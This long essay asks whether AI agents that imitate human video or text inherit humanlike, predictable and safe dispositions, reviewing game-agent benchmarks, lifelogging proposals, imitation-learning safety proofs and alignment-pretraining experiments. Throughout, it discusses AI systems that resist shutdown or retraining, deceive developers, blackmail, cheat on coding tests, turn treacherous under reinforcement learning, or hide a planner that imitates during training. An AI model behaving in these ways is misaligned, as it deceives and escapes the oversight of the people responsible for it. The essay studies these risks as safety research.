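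General-purpose models pretrained largely on text can now use the same software. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared many agents on two benchmarks. In one, agents receive written instructions in Minecraft. In the other, they play five 3D games in a different game engine, which pause while the agent decides what to do. Those games are scored from 0 to 1.

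| Agent | Gameplay used in training | Minecraft instructions | Five 3D games |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | About 70,000 hours | 3.5% | – |
| STEVE-1 | About 70,750 hours | 5.0% | – |
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours | – | 0.064 |
| Game-TARS MoE-mini | About 22,000 hours | 64.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None listed | 68.9% | – |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | None listed | 74.3% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | None listed | 82.7% | – |
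| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None listed | – | 0.473 |
| Script2Play | 150 hours | 69.6% | 0.640 |

VPT was not good at following instructions, but STEVE-1, a later version trained to follow them, hardly did better. NitroGen can't take instructions at all, so it had to infer each game's goal. On the three of the five games that have figures for random play, NitroGen averaged 0.06, compared with 0.03 for random play.

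Script2Play is Liu and colleagues' own agent. To make its training data, an AI coding agent wrote dozens of small games and programs that could play them. These programs had access to information hidden from an ordinary player, such as the exact position of every enemy, but acted only through the keyboard and mouse. The researchers kept the successful games and used them to train a 4-billion-parameter model that could already process text and pictures.

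They also trained two copies of that model on 8.7 hours of Minecraft each, one on human play and the other on the programs' play. On tasks that neither copy had practised, the one trained on the programs' play did 10 to 18 percentage points better. So an hour of ordinary human play can teach much less than an hour in which the player has a stated goal and always reaches it, which makes the enormous number of hours on YouTube less impressive.

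Language-model agents are far better at using computers than any agent that has come from video. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of a set of desktop tasks without writing code or receiving a text description of the screen. The harder OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI. Steel's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 as reaching 77.9% of the checkpoints within these tasks and fully completing 41.7% of the tasks, although Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and the grading. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional jobs, Snorkel AI reports scores of about 47% for the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

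These figures don't show what video could achieve with the same resources, because Standard Intelligence had six employees when it announced its funding and its rivals are some of the richest companies in the world. According to Standard Intelligence, developers usually train language-model agents on screenshots annotated by contractors and then give them reinforcement learning on particular tasks, so these agents have learned from much more than text. Screens also suit language models unusually well because they display far more writing than a physical setting such as a kitchen contains.

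### What a recording of a screen leaves out

Text gives an agent things that a screen recording often lacks, including a stated goal, a way to reason, and knowledge that nobody showed on screen.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GameHorizon Suite*, tested whether written goals help AI models predict a player's next actions. They paid 100 experienced players to record 5,000 hours of play across 21 games, and used a model to describe in writing what the player was doing over seconds and over minutes. They then asked AI models to choose the player's next actions from four options. Adding these written goals to the images raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. The datasets for VPT, NitroGen and D2E contain no such descriptions.

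Reasoning in words lets an agent work out what to do in a game it has never seen. *PlayCraft* (2026) describes agents based on models such as GPT-6 that infer a game's rules from screenshots, test their guesses and use what they learn in the next attempt. They can also use prior knowledge of games of that type. FDM-1 doesn't reason in words before it acts, and NitroGen has no memory of earlier frames.

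Some of the knowledge that guides people's work also never appears on the screen. If a recording shows an accountant moving an expense from one column to another, the reason may be a tax rule that she learned ten years ago. A video model would have to infer the rule from many such moves, while a language model's training text may state it. Video models can learn from documents that people open on the screen, but this takes far more tokens than learning from the text directly. FDM-1's encoder uses 10,000 tokens for a minute of video. Somebody reading at 250 words a minute gets through about 330 tokens of text in that time, so the recording takes roughly 30 times as many tokens as the document itself.

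### Where speed and smooth movement matter

Advocates of video reply that much of what people do on computers isn't verbal. Dragging a curve into shape or steering around a bend requires many small corrections, each depending on the result of the last. Standard Intelligence argues that agents which look at occasional screenshots and reason between them can't do such work. Its own system takes 11 milliseconds to capture the screen and pass an action back, a third of the time between video frames at 30 frames per second, while an agent that reasons for two seconds misses 60 frames.

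Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues more broadly that language-model agents are slow and expensive and tend to avoid the interface altogether. It calls larger models and more tokens a dead end. When the company wrote this in July, the best agent completed 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0. Claude Fable 5.1 has since scored roughly twice that, though the two results aren't strictly comparable. The agents also aren't slow by human standards on office work. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on that benchmark, less than half the time a skilled person would need.

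The complaint about speed is stronger for tasks that continue while the agent is thinking. Even with the game paused, none of the language-model agents that Liu and colleagues list scored above 0.2 on an obstacle course that requires well-timed jumps, while Script2Play averaged 0.374 over five attempts. But in a game about escaping from a room, GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 and Script2Play scored 0.42. Wang and colleagues similarly describe specialised game agents as quick to act but poor at planning, and general models as good at planning but slow to act. In one of their examples, Gemini 3.6 Flash correctly identifies what it has to build but puts the pieces in the wrong place.

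Script2Play shows, however, that an agent can learn quick control without any internet video, from 150 hours of artificial play on top of a model that already understood text and pictures. But when Liu and colleagues left the combat games out of the training data, the agent scored zero at shooting monsters, so somebody has to think of each kind of skill and have a program demonstrate it. A program can demonstrate shooting and jumping because it can calculate the right move. Demonstrating how to edit a film or model a face would be much harder, because no formula gives the next step. Video may still be useful for such tasks, since a great many recordings show people doing them.

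## Whether imitating human video would give agents humanlike and predictable dispositions

Language models may be better at using computers than anything trained on video, but some people want agents to learn from video for another reason. An agent that learned from people might behave as people do. It would then have humanlike dispositions, meaning stable tendencies to behave in certain ways across situations, including new ones. The argument has three steps:

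1. A good imitator does what the people it learned from would do in the same situation.
2. We have lived among people all our lives, so we know roughly what they do, even in situations we have never seen them in.
3. We can therefore anticipate what a good imitator will do in new situations.

Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, imagines a robot heading to a coffee machine with a baby in its path. Almost anyone would walk round the baby, and we know this without having seen that exact scene. A robot that copied people well would do the same, but one trained only to make coffee quickly might not, unless its designers had planned for babies.

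The argument applies only to agents that imitate, which excludes many systems built on video. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from video how scenes change, but it chooses the action its world model predicts will lead to the pictured goal, regardless of what a person would have done. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes illustrates the difference with Ahmed, a man queuing for ice cream. Someone watching Ahmed learns that queuing leads to ice cream and that nobody minds. An observer with no social feelings could use these facts like any others, but they wouldn't make the observer want to queue. Similarly, a planner trained on a million hours of video of considerate people could predict their behaviour very well without being considerate itself.

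### A proposal to record a thousand lives

*Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2024, gives the most detailed argument for video. It proposes that volunteers wear cameras during all their waking hours for several years. A model would then learn to predict what a particular person does next from everything that person has recorded so far. Barcari, Gamez and Grig (2024) made a similar proposal a few weeks earlier in *Recording First-person Experiences to Build a New Type of Foundation Model*.

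A thousand volunteers recording 14 hours a day for five years would produce about 25.6 million hours of video, over 25 times as much as Dyna Robotics used. The author estimates the cost at $1.37 million, made up of $300,000 for cameras, $770,000 for storage and $300,000 for running the project. That is about five cents per hour of video, but it excludes the cost of training a model and assumes the volunteers are unpaid. Paying them the extra 10 yuan an hour that some Chinese sewing workers earn for wearing cameras would add about 255 million yuan, more than 20 times the original budget.

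The author expects video to constrain a model more than text does. Since text omits most of the thinking and experience behind it, many mental processes could have produced the same page. A model that learns the wrong one may predict ordinary text well but behave strangely in unfamiliar situations. A continuous recording of the writer's life would include the conversations and abandoned drafts that came before the page, so fewer processes would fit. The author thinks a model that predicted such recordings well would have to work much as a human mind does, and would therefore respond to new situations much as a person would.

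The author admits that video doesn't record thoughts and leaves more possibilities open than detailed measurements of the brain would. Nobody has tested whether it leaves few enough for agents trained on it to be humanlike and predictable. The argument also gives little support to training on internet video, since an edited cookery programme shows as little of how it was made as an edited essay does.

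One reader replied that most video contains so little information that a written description could replace it. *Can ChatGPT Learn My Life* (2025) describes a small project in which one person recorded first-person video, turned it into written summaries and fine-tuned GPT-4o on them. Training on summaries takes much less compute, but they leave out the detail that was supposed to constrain the model.

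The author makes fairly modest claims about safety, namely that the model's values would be no worse than those of the people it copied and that its intelligence would at first be roughly human. Developers could also choose whom to copy, for example people with the skills and desire to work on AI safety.

### Why an imitator that seized power would be a poor one

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the worst case, in which an AI takes control of humanity and then causes or allows human extinction. No human has ever controlled all of humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An AI that did both would be easy to tell apart from any human, so it would be a very poor imitation, whereas training pushes an imitator to imitate well.

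We can put this in numbers. Suppose that for every possible event, the probabilities when the imitator acts and when a person acts differ by at most η. Then for any event E,

P(E if the imitator acts) ≤ P(E if a person acts) + η

If people never do something and η is one in a million, the imitator does it at most once in a million runs. Keeping η small is the hard part, because errors can compound.

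Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a result of this kind for an imitator that cannot start over. The imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each of the demonstrator's actions and, with the leftover probability, asks the demonstrator what to do. This limits the chance that events that would be unlikely with the demonstrator acting will happen with the imitator acting. The requests quickly become rarer, but as with DAgger, a demonstrator must be available to answer them.

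### Predicting people and being like them

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues that a model can predict people without being like them. He compares it to an actress who knows somebody well enough to predict and act out their mistakes without being prone to them herself. He also argues that predicting behaviour can take more intelligence than producing it. Anyone can make up a nonsense word, but to predict it, a model must work out what the speaker was thinking. Since predicting humans is different from being human, and harder, Yudkowsky says it would be surprising if models came to think as humans do.

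Readers objected that this argument is about the task, while the title makes a claim about the models. Training may reward better-than-human prediction without determining how the model achieves it. The case for imitation also doesn't require the model to think like a human, as long as it behaves like one. People who know the character can predict what the actress will do as long as she stays in her role, so they need to worry only if something could make her stop acting.

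Yudkowsky points out that someone who predicts how a flint will chip doesn't do it by behaving like a flint. This objection is stronger for video than for text in one respect, because a model trained on a kitchen video has to predict steam, shadows and a swinging door as well as the cook, and it may represent her as one more moving object. A policy trained to predict only her actions would have less of this problem, but developers would first have to recover those actions from the video.

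### The same conduct for different reasons

Suppose a shop assistant never takes money from the till. He may be honest, or he may hold back only because his manager is watching. A thousand days of video with the manager in the shop would fit both explanations, so a model trained to imitate him could learn either disposition. One day of video with the manager away would do more to distinguish the two than another thousand days with her present.

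David Krueger raised a related worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* An imitator that copies human decisions well has probably learned something like human planning, and it might use that planning for a different goal. Cohen and Hutter's version of the objection is that the simplest description of a person's behavior may be that they achieve some goal in the best possible way, and the best way to guarantee almost any goal might be to take over the world first. Cohen and Hutter reply that even the most painstaking human effort looks nothing like this, so a model clever enough to take over the world could tell the difference. This answers the extreme case well, but it doesn't help with the shop assistant, because honesty and fear of the manager look the same on video.

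Cohen and Hutter also consider the possibility that a hidden planner inside the model imitates people during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. They argue that such a planner would contribute almost nothing to the model's predictions, so further training would tend to put the planner's parameters to better use. The planner would also have no particular reason to believe in a world that continues after the current training step. They admit that the argument about parameters isn't conclusive.

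Byrnes thinks we can reasonably infer kind motives from an imitator's kind behaviour. When people are kind in internet text, they seldom turn out to have been plotting something, so a model that continues such text will seldom turn on anyone either. The same should be true of video if the model learns to continue people's actions.

Video usually leaves out people's reasons for acting, which text often gives. A film of a nurse checking a dose twice doesn't show whether she is worried about the patient or about an inspection, though her diary might. Lifelogging would help by recording her on quiet nights as well as inspection days, along with what she says to colleagues. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* suggests recording researchers' screens and keystrokes with a running spoken commentary, which would link actions to reasons. However, people can be wrong about their own motives,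 and few would keep up a commentary on everyday chores for five years.

### Whom the model copies

A model trained on internet video has watched a vast number of people, and it has to act like one of them or like a mixture. Suppose one person in 100 always leaves hot pans unattended and the other 99 never do. A model that picked one person and stuck to them would probably be safe with pans. If it picked again on each of 100 occasions, the chance that it would leave a pan unattended at least once would be

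1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The mixture would then be less reliable than 99 of the 100 people it had learned from.

Language models have the same problem, and developers use post-training to make them behave consistently as one character, such as Anthropic's Claude. Bostock thinks this works well with current models. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay quotes an earlier account of language models as "simulators" of many possible characters. Its author meant the account to cover models trained on pixels too, so post-training might also make a video model behave consistently as one character. Under the lifelogging proposal, the model would instead be given a person's past recordings to indicate whom to copy.

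With third-person video, the model also has to work out which person in view it should act as and what that person sees. For example, a cook filmed from across the kitchen sees the chopping board from above.

People on film are not typical either. YouTube mostly shows people who are happy to be watched, doing things they are willing to share. Lifelogging would attract people who are prepared to record five years of their lives. The lifelogging proposal leaves open how much volunteers could withhold before their data lost its value, and whether they should be able to delete recordings. Volunteers would probably leave out quarrels, illness and things they were ashamed of, which are the kinds of situations where we would most want to know what an agent would do.

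The camera also affects people much as the manager in the shop does. Video can't show what people do when nobody is filming them. A robot trained on it might always behave as if it were on camera, which a developer might welcome, or it might behave well only when it thinks somebody is watching. The video couldn't rule out the second possibility. Volunteers might forget about the camera after a few months, which would make their recordings more useful.

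### What reinforcement learning changes

Few of the strongest agents learn only by imitation. VPT and Physical Intelligence's robots, for example, improved a lot through practice. Byrnes argues that such practice can displace what a model learned from imitating people.

Byrnes describes three kinds of behaviour in a language model: kindness that lasts, kindness that would turn into betrayal if the opportunity arose, and behaviour that isn't kind at all. In his account, lasting kindness is much more common than the treacherous kind after pretraining. Training on human approval removes most of the unkind behaviour but leaves the ratio between the two kinds of kindness unchanged, because it can't distinguish them. Training that rewards success by any means then makes treachery relatively more common. Byrnes calls this account oversimplified, and his proportions are not measurements. He supports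 it partly with reports that models rewarded for success by any means lie and cheat more than earlier ones.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence; 2026), Byrnes says that an AI can do impressive things either by copying people who do them or by searching for actions that achieve a goal. He thinks search makes an AI ruthless by default. For example, a rule against lying turns into a rule against getting caught. He also thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people have already done, so developers who want more will turn to search.

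One reader replied that people invented writing without being ruthless, so an AI that imitated them well enough could do the same. Byrnes answered that language models can imitate a person before or after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not how the person changes during that month. He thinks a model that had watched 1,000 people learn the subject would know it but still couldn't learn a very different one as they would. The lifelogging proposal would supply this kind of data by recording 1,000 people learning things over five years. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents that learned how to experiment from recordings, so Byrnes may be too pessimistic, although the agents' tasks were far simpler.

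Developers often try to preserve what a model learned from people by penalising the new policy π for departing from the imitator β. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which for a single choice of action is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) × log₂(π(a)/β(a))

If the imitator gives an action zero probability, the penalty for a policy that takes the action is infinite. But in an unfamiliar situation, a sensible imitator gives some probability to many actions, because it has little evidence of what people would do. If it gives an action a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty for a policy that is certain to take that action is only about 10 bits, even if no person would ever take it.

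*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this weakness affects even an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours the simpler ones. Once something new happens that is simple to describe, a policy can get nearly the highest possible reward at a small total penalty. In a house, such an event could be the first power cut or the first day the baby crawls. More human data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that are still new, and it does so extremely slowly.

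Cohen and colleagues also tested Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. It tended not to give simple behaviour a very low probability, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning exploited this, with results that were bad but not catastrophic. They suggest replacing the usual imitator with one that asks for help when it is uncertain. In theory this would solve the problem, but the exact method takes too much computation to test.

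Bostock expects a humanlike character to change under heavy training, even if it never becomes treacherous, because people develop their values through experience and reflection, while a model trained on huge numbers of programming and mathematics problems would develop differently. One reader replied that the motives reinforced throughout training would probably persist as the model became more capable. Another pointed out that nobody knows how a large increase in intelligence would affect a person's values either.

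### Humanlike, predictable and safe

An agent that kept all its human habits might still be dangerous, because people can be. Cohen and Hutter's observation that no human has ever controlled humanity may show only that nobody has been able to. Most people would still not want humanity to die out, but a tyrant can do enormous harm without causing extinction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from the research organisation LawZero, warns that AIs with humanlike drives and superhuman abilities could be dangerous.

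In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently humanlike AIs probably can too. He adds that these AIs would need good social motives, which nobody yet knows how to program.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) thinks an AI with strange, inhuman motives could still be safe if it followed instructions and reliably refused certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. It would have to do this only in the situations it actually met, not every imaginable one. He compares such an AI to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use, even on unfamiliar pictures.

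Humanlike dispositions wouldn't guarantee safety either. Carlsmith notes that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, so an agent that imitated them faithfully might resist being switched off or retrained. In another essay, Carlsmith discusses how the usual reasons for distrusting an AI with great power can extend to humans.

The argument from imitation tends to treat "humanlike", "predictable" and "safe" as if they went together. The table shows how they can come apart.

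| Example | Humanlike? | Predictable? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lift | No | Yes | Yes |
| A copy of a careful friend | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| A copy of a habitual drunk driver | Yes | Yes | No |
| A copy of a stranger | Yes | Only roughly | Unknown |

Carlsmith does agree that alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in a new situation. This supports a narrower version of the argument, that resembling people makes an agent easier to predict but doesn't make it safe.

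Humanlike behavior can also mislead people about what a robot will do in other situations. Someone who sees a robot walk round a baby will probably assume that it would also walk round a sleeping dog, which would be a safe assumption about a person. Whether the robot would do so depends on what the model learned from its videos and what later training changed, so its developers would have to test it with a dog.

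## What experiments show about dispositions learned from human data

Cohen and Hutter, Byrnes, and Carlsmith reason about what an imitator would do, but only experiments can show how much of the behavior in its training data a real model keeps. Most of the relevant experiments have used text.

### Changing what the text says about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether language models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AI systems behaving badly. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most mentions of AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI faced a difficult choice. The AI chose badly in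 one model's documents and well in the other's, and the documents explained why it had rejected the alternative.

Each model then answered 4,174 questions as an AI assistant. Every question had an aligned option, which respected the developers' wishes, and a misaligned one, such as deceiving them to avoid being shut down. The invented documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned answers before post-training.

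| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and only the good ones made a difference in scenarios the documents hadn't covered.

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When the prompt asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model with good examples gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. This gap of 25 points was smaller than the 36 points measured before post-training, but the earlier test used a different prompt. The model with bad examples also gave fewer misaligned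 answers than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

These large effects were measured on a narrow test. A model that picks the better of two written options may have learned what a good AI is supposed to say, and might act differently when carrying out a task. The models were also small by current standards and had no reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

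OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test that fills some of these gaps. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. They then used reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and coding to teach all three to reason, with no safety training.

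On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. In most of the chat tests, which covered topics including deception and blackmail, the models trained on the good and bad documents scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. In one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on the bad documents behaved better than the one trained on the good documents. In tests where the models worked as agents, for example on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

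The reasoning training and the more realistic tests are likelier explanations for the weak results than the timing of the documents, which OpenAI added after pretraining. When Tice and colleagues added a similar amount of good text at the very end of their own training, it worked almost as well as adding it throughout. Further reinforcement learning improved the scores on every chat test except blackmail, which is slight evidence against Byrnes's expectation that such training makes models ruthless.

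### The assistant as a character

Why would stories about AI affect how an AI behaves? Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, answer with a version of the idea that language models simulate many characters, including fictional ones. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If c is a possible character and y is its response to a message x, each training example changes the probabilities roughly as

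p(c | x, y) ∝ p(y | x, c) × p(c)

Suppose one character in 100 is malicious and hides security flaws in half of the programs it writes, while the others leave such flaws in 1% of theirs. After we see one flawed program, the probability that its author is malicious rises from 1% to about 34%. But if the user had asked for a flawed program, both kinds of character would have written one, and the probability would stay at 1%.

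Models trained to write insecure code without being asked may start expressing a wish to harm people, even in conversations unrelated to code. This doesn't happen when the training prompts ask for the insecure code. Other researchers found a pattern of activity inside one of the affected models that controlled the change. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Another group found an internal measure of how much a character resembles the Assistant, and it was already there before post-training.

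Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message reporting a coin toss. Heads would give the Assistant a task it liked, and tails one it disliked. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The pretrained model showed little preference across many versions of this experiment. Post-training had therefore affected the model's predictions of the user's words as well as the Assistant's.

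An assistant can also pick up preferences from human characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on short stories about people helping each other. In some stories, the helper gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narrator hinted that the helper disliked them, for example by describing fingers that stopped mid-keystroke. After training on these stories, the assistant chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories that hinted the helper liked spreadsheets. The preference also spread to logic puzzles, which weren't in the stories.

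A camera could have recorded those finger gestures, so this is the closest the text experiments come to video. But the model had already learned from text what such gestures usually mean, and the narrator added suggestive metaphors that a video would not contain.

The assistant also copied some characters more than others. When helpful and dismissive characters had different odd habits, it showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. Nobody has tested whether the same happens with video, but if it does, a robot trained to be helpful might copy the considerate people in its training videos more than the others.

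### Agents that imitate players

The best evidence about agents that copy what people do on screen comes from games. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on 9,875 hours of recorded play and controller inputs from the team combat game *Bleeding Edge*. They point out that such a policy copies novices and malicious players along with good ones. Their project page, *Aligning Agents like LLMs*, has clips of unwanted behaviour that their policy learned.

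Jelley and colleagues tested their agent on a simple task, in which each player begins on a small island and has to run to one of three launch pads. The agent reached a pad in 56% of runs and favoured the middle one, as people do. Further training on 300 successful recordings raised the success rate to 89%. They then trained a second model to score runs, using comparisons that favoured the left pad, and used its scores for reinforcement learning. After about a day's worth of play, the agent consistently went to the left pad.

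Training the agent to go to the right-hand pad was harder. Only 1% of its successful runs to that pad had begun on the right-hand side of the island, so from there it rarely did anything the training could reward. It succeeded only about 40% of the time until the researchers had it imitate its own highest-scoring runs before preference training. Preference training can therefore make an agent stick to one of the things people do, but it works slowly if the agent rarely does that thing to begin with. Software generated the comparisons in this experiment, and a choice of launch pad reveals little about character.

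Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, came closer to measuring dispositions. They trained a similar policy on 7,907 hours of the same game and compared it with people. Some people were much more willing to fight than others, but the policy ran away in nearly all of its games. It also played alone about 70% of the time, compared with 44% for people using one of the game's characters. The policy's behavior varied less than that of the people it learned from.

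This may reflect a lack of skill, since an agent that can't aim is better off avoiding fights. The test games also lasted only one minute. Readiness to fight isn't very stable in people either. Of 23 people who had often played two particular characters, 11 switched between mostly fighting and mostly fleeing when they changed character.

Both groups used recorded inputs, so their agents didn't have to learn from unlabelled video. The closest measurement for a video-pretrained agent comes from a 2022 Minecraft contest whose entrants could start from OpenAI's VPT (*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, 2023). The tasks included building a house in a village without damaging the village. For *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), 65 people made 3,049 comparisons between videos of the agents and of two human experts. They judged which player had done better, which seemed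 more human and, for some tasks, which had caused less harm. No machine-learning agent beat the human experts on any question.

Milani and colleagues expected an agent that pressed buttons at random to do badly on every question except the one about harm. An agent that achieves nothing may do little damage, so a low harm score is weak evidence of good conduct. Some of the agents' odd behaviour also had little to do with their dispositions. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes some of VPT's failures in these tasks to its short memory, which kept it from carrying out long plans.

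The usual method in this field is to ask judges whether a player seems human, according to *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025). But judges may react mainly to style, such as jerky camera movements.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) uses a more objective measure, based on the cooperative card game Hanabi. Players can't see their own cards and have to rely on a limited number of hints. Experienced players sometimes use a hint about one card to send a message about another. Fukushima and Puphal calculated how often each play should fail if hints had only their literal meaning. After indirect colour hints, people's plays failed 61 percentage points less often than calculated, compared with 14 points for the most advanced agents that had learned without human games.

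People made such plays less than 3% of the time, so a policy cloned from human games could fail to learn this convention and still predict most moves well. The same could happen with human judgement, because people may rarely have to show it. For example, a robot could learn nearly everything in a million hours of housework and still not learn what people do when a child reaches for a hot pan.

No one appears to have published measurements in 2025 or 2026 of risk-taking, honesty or social conduct in a game agent pretrained on video. The robot studies described earlier measured success rates and prediction errors, which don't show how a robot treats people when it has a choice during a task.

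### What may carry over from text to video

The mechanism Marks and colleagues describe doesn't depend on words. A person's earlier behaviour helps predict what they will do next, so if a video shows a cook wiping up every spill, a model should predict that she will put the knives away too. A video model could therefore learn to represent careful and careless people.

Dispositions are much easier to learn from text than from video, because text often states people's values and reasons, as Tice and colleagues' documents did. Video mostly shows routine physical activity, during which careful and careless people usually look the same. Speech in videos would help, but a model that learned its values from speech would still have learned them from language.

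Text also describes AI systems, and these descriptions may affect an assistant's behaviour because it learns in post-training that it is an AI. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that newer models may also pick up behaviour from earlier models' answers and from what people write about those models. Video of housework contains few stories about robots that kill people, which may be an advantage. But it also doesn't show a robot how to respond when somebody wants to switch it off, since no human in the footage has been in that position.

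Marks and colleagues expect models to reuse human characters partly because post-training consists of conversations, in which a human character could plausibly say what the Assistant says. They think this could change if developers train models to handle unfamiliar kinds of data or to run physical equipment directly. Training a robot to output joint movements may be such a case.

Many robot models, including π₀.₅, also contain a language model. If a robot running one of them behaved considerately, it might have learned to do so from text, so its behavior would be weak evidence about what can be learned from video.

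### A test for inherited dispositions

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives a helpful definition of a persona. A person may write formally at work and casually to friends but still have the same values. A test should therefore vary style and values separately, then put the agent in situations where copying what it has seen isn't enough.

Minecraft would be a cheap place to try this:

1. Record four groups of players doing the same farming and building jobs in villages. Two groups protect the villagers' property, for example by shutting gates and walking round crops, and two don't bother. Within each pair, one group plays quickly and the other slowly. All four use buckets of water on their crops, and nobody ever sees a fire.
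2. Train four copies of a model from scratch on the same web video, adding one group's recordings to each. Use no text or speech, and infer the actions with one inverse dynamics model.
3. Put each agent near a fire that is spreading towards a villager's house. All four have learned to pour water, but none has seen anyone use it on a fire.
4. Train all four by reinforcement learning on an unrelated goal, such as finding diamonds, and repeat the test.

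If P is the share of trials in which an agent puts out the fire, the effect of the players' values is

½ × [(P(protective, quick) − P(careless, quick)) + (P(protective, slow) − P(careless, slow))]

Suppose agents trained on quick protective players put out the fire in 60% of trials, those trained on slow protective players in 50%, and the other two groups in 20% each. The average effect of training on protective players would then be 35 percentage points. An agent that had copied only surface habits would still shut gates and keep its group's pace, but it would be no more likely than the others to save the house. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with other players and other emergencies, in case one group of players happened to use water more often.

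The fourth step matters because OpenAI found so little difference between its models after reasoning training. In a harder version, the villagers' houses would be the quickest source of wood, so protecting them would slow the agent down.

The same experiment could test whether humanlike agents are predictable. People who had watched only the training recordings would guess what each agent would do about the fire. If their guesses were no more accurate for the agents trained on protective players than for an agent trained only by reinforcement learning, learning from people would not have made the agents easier to predict.
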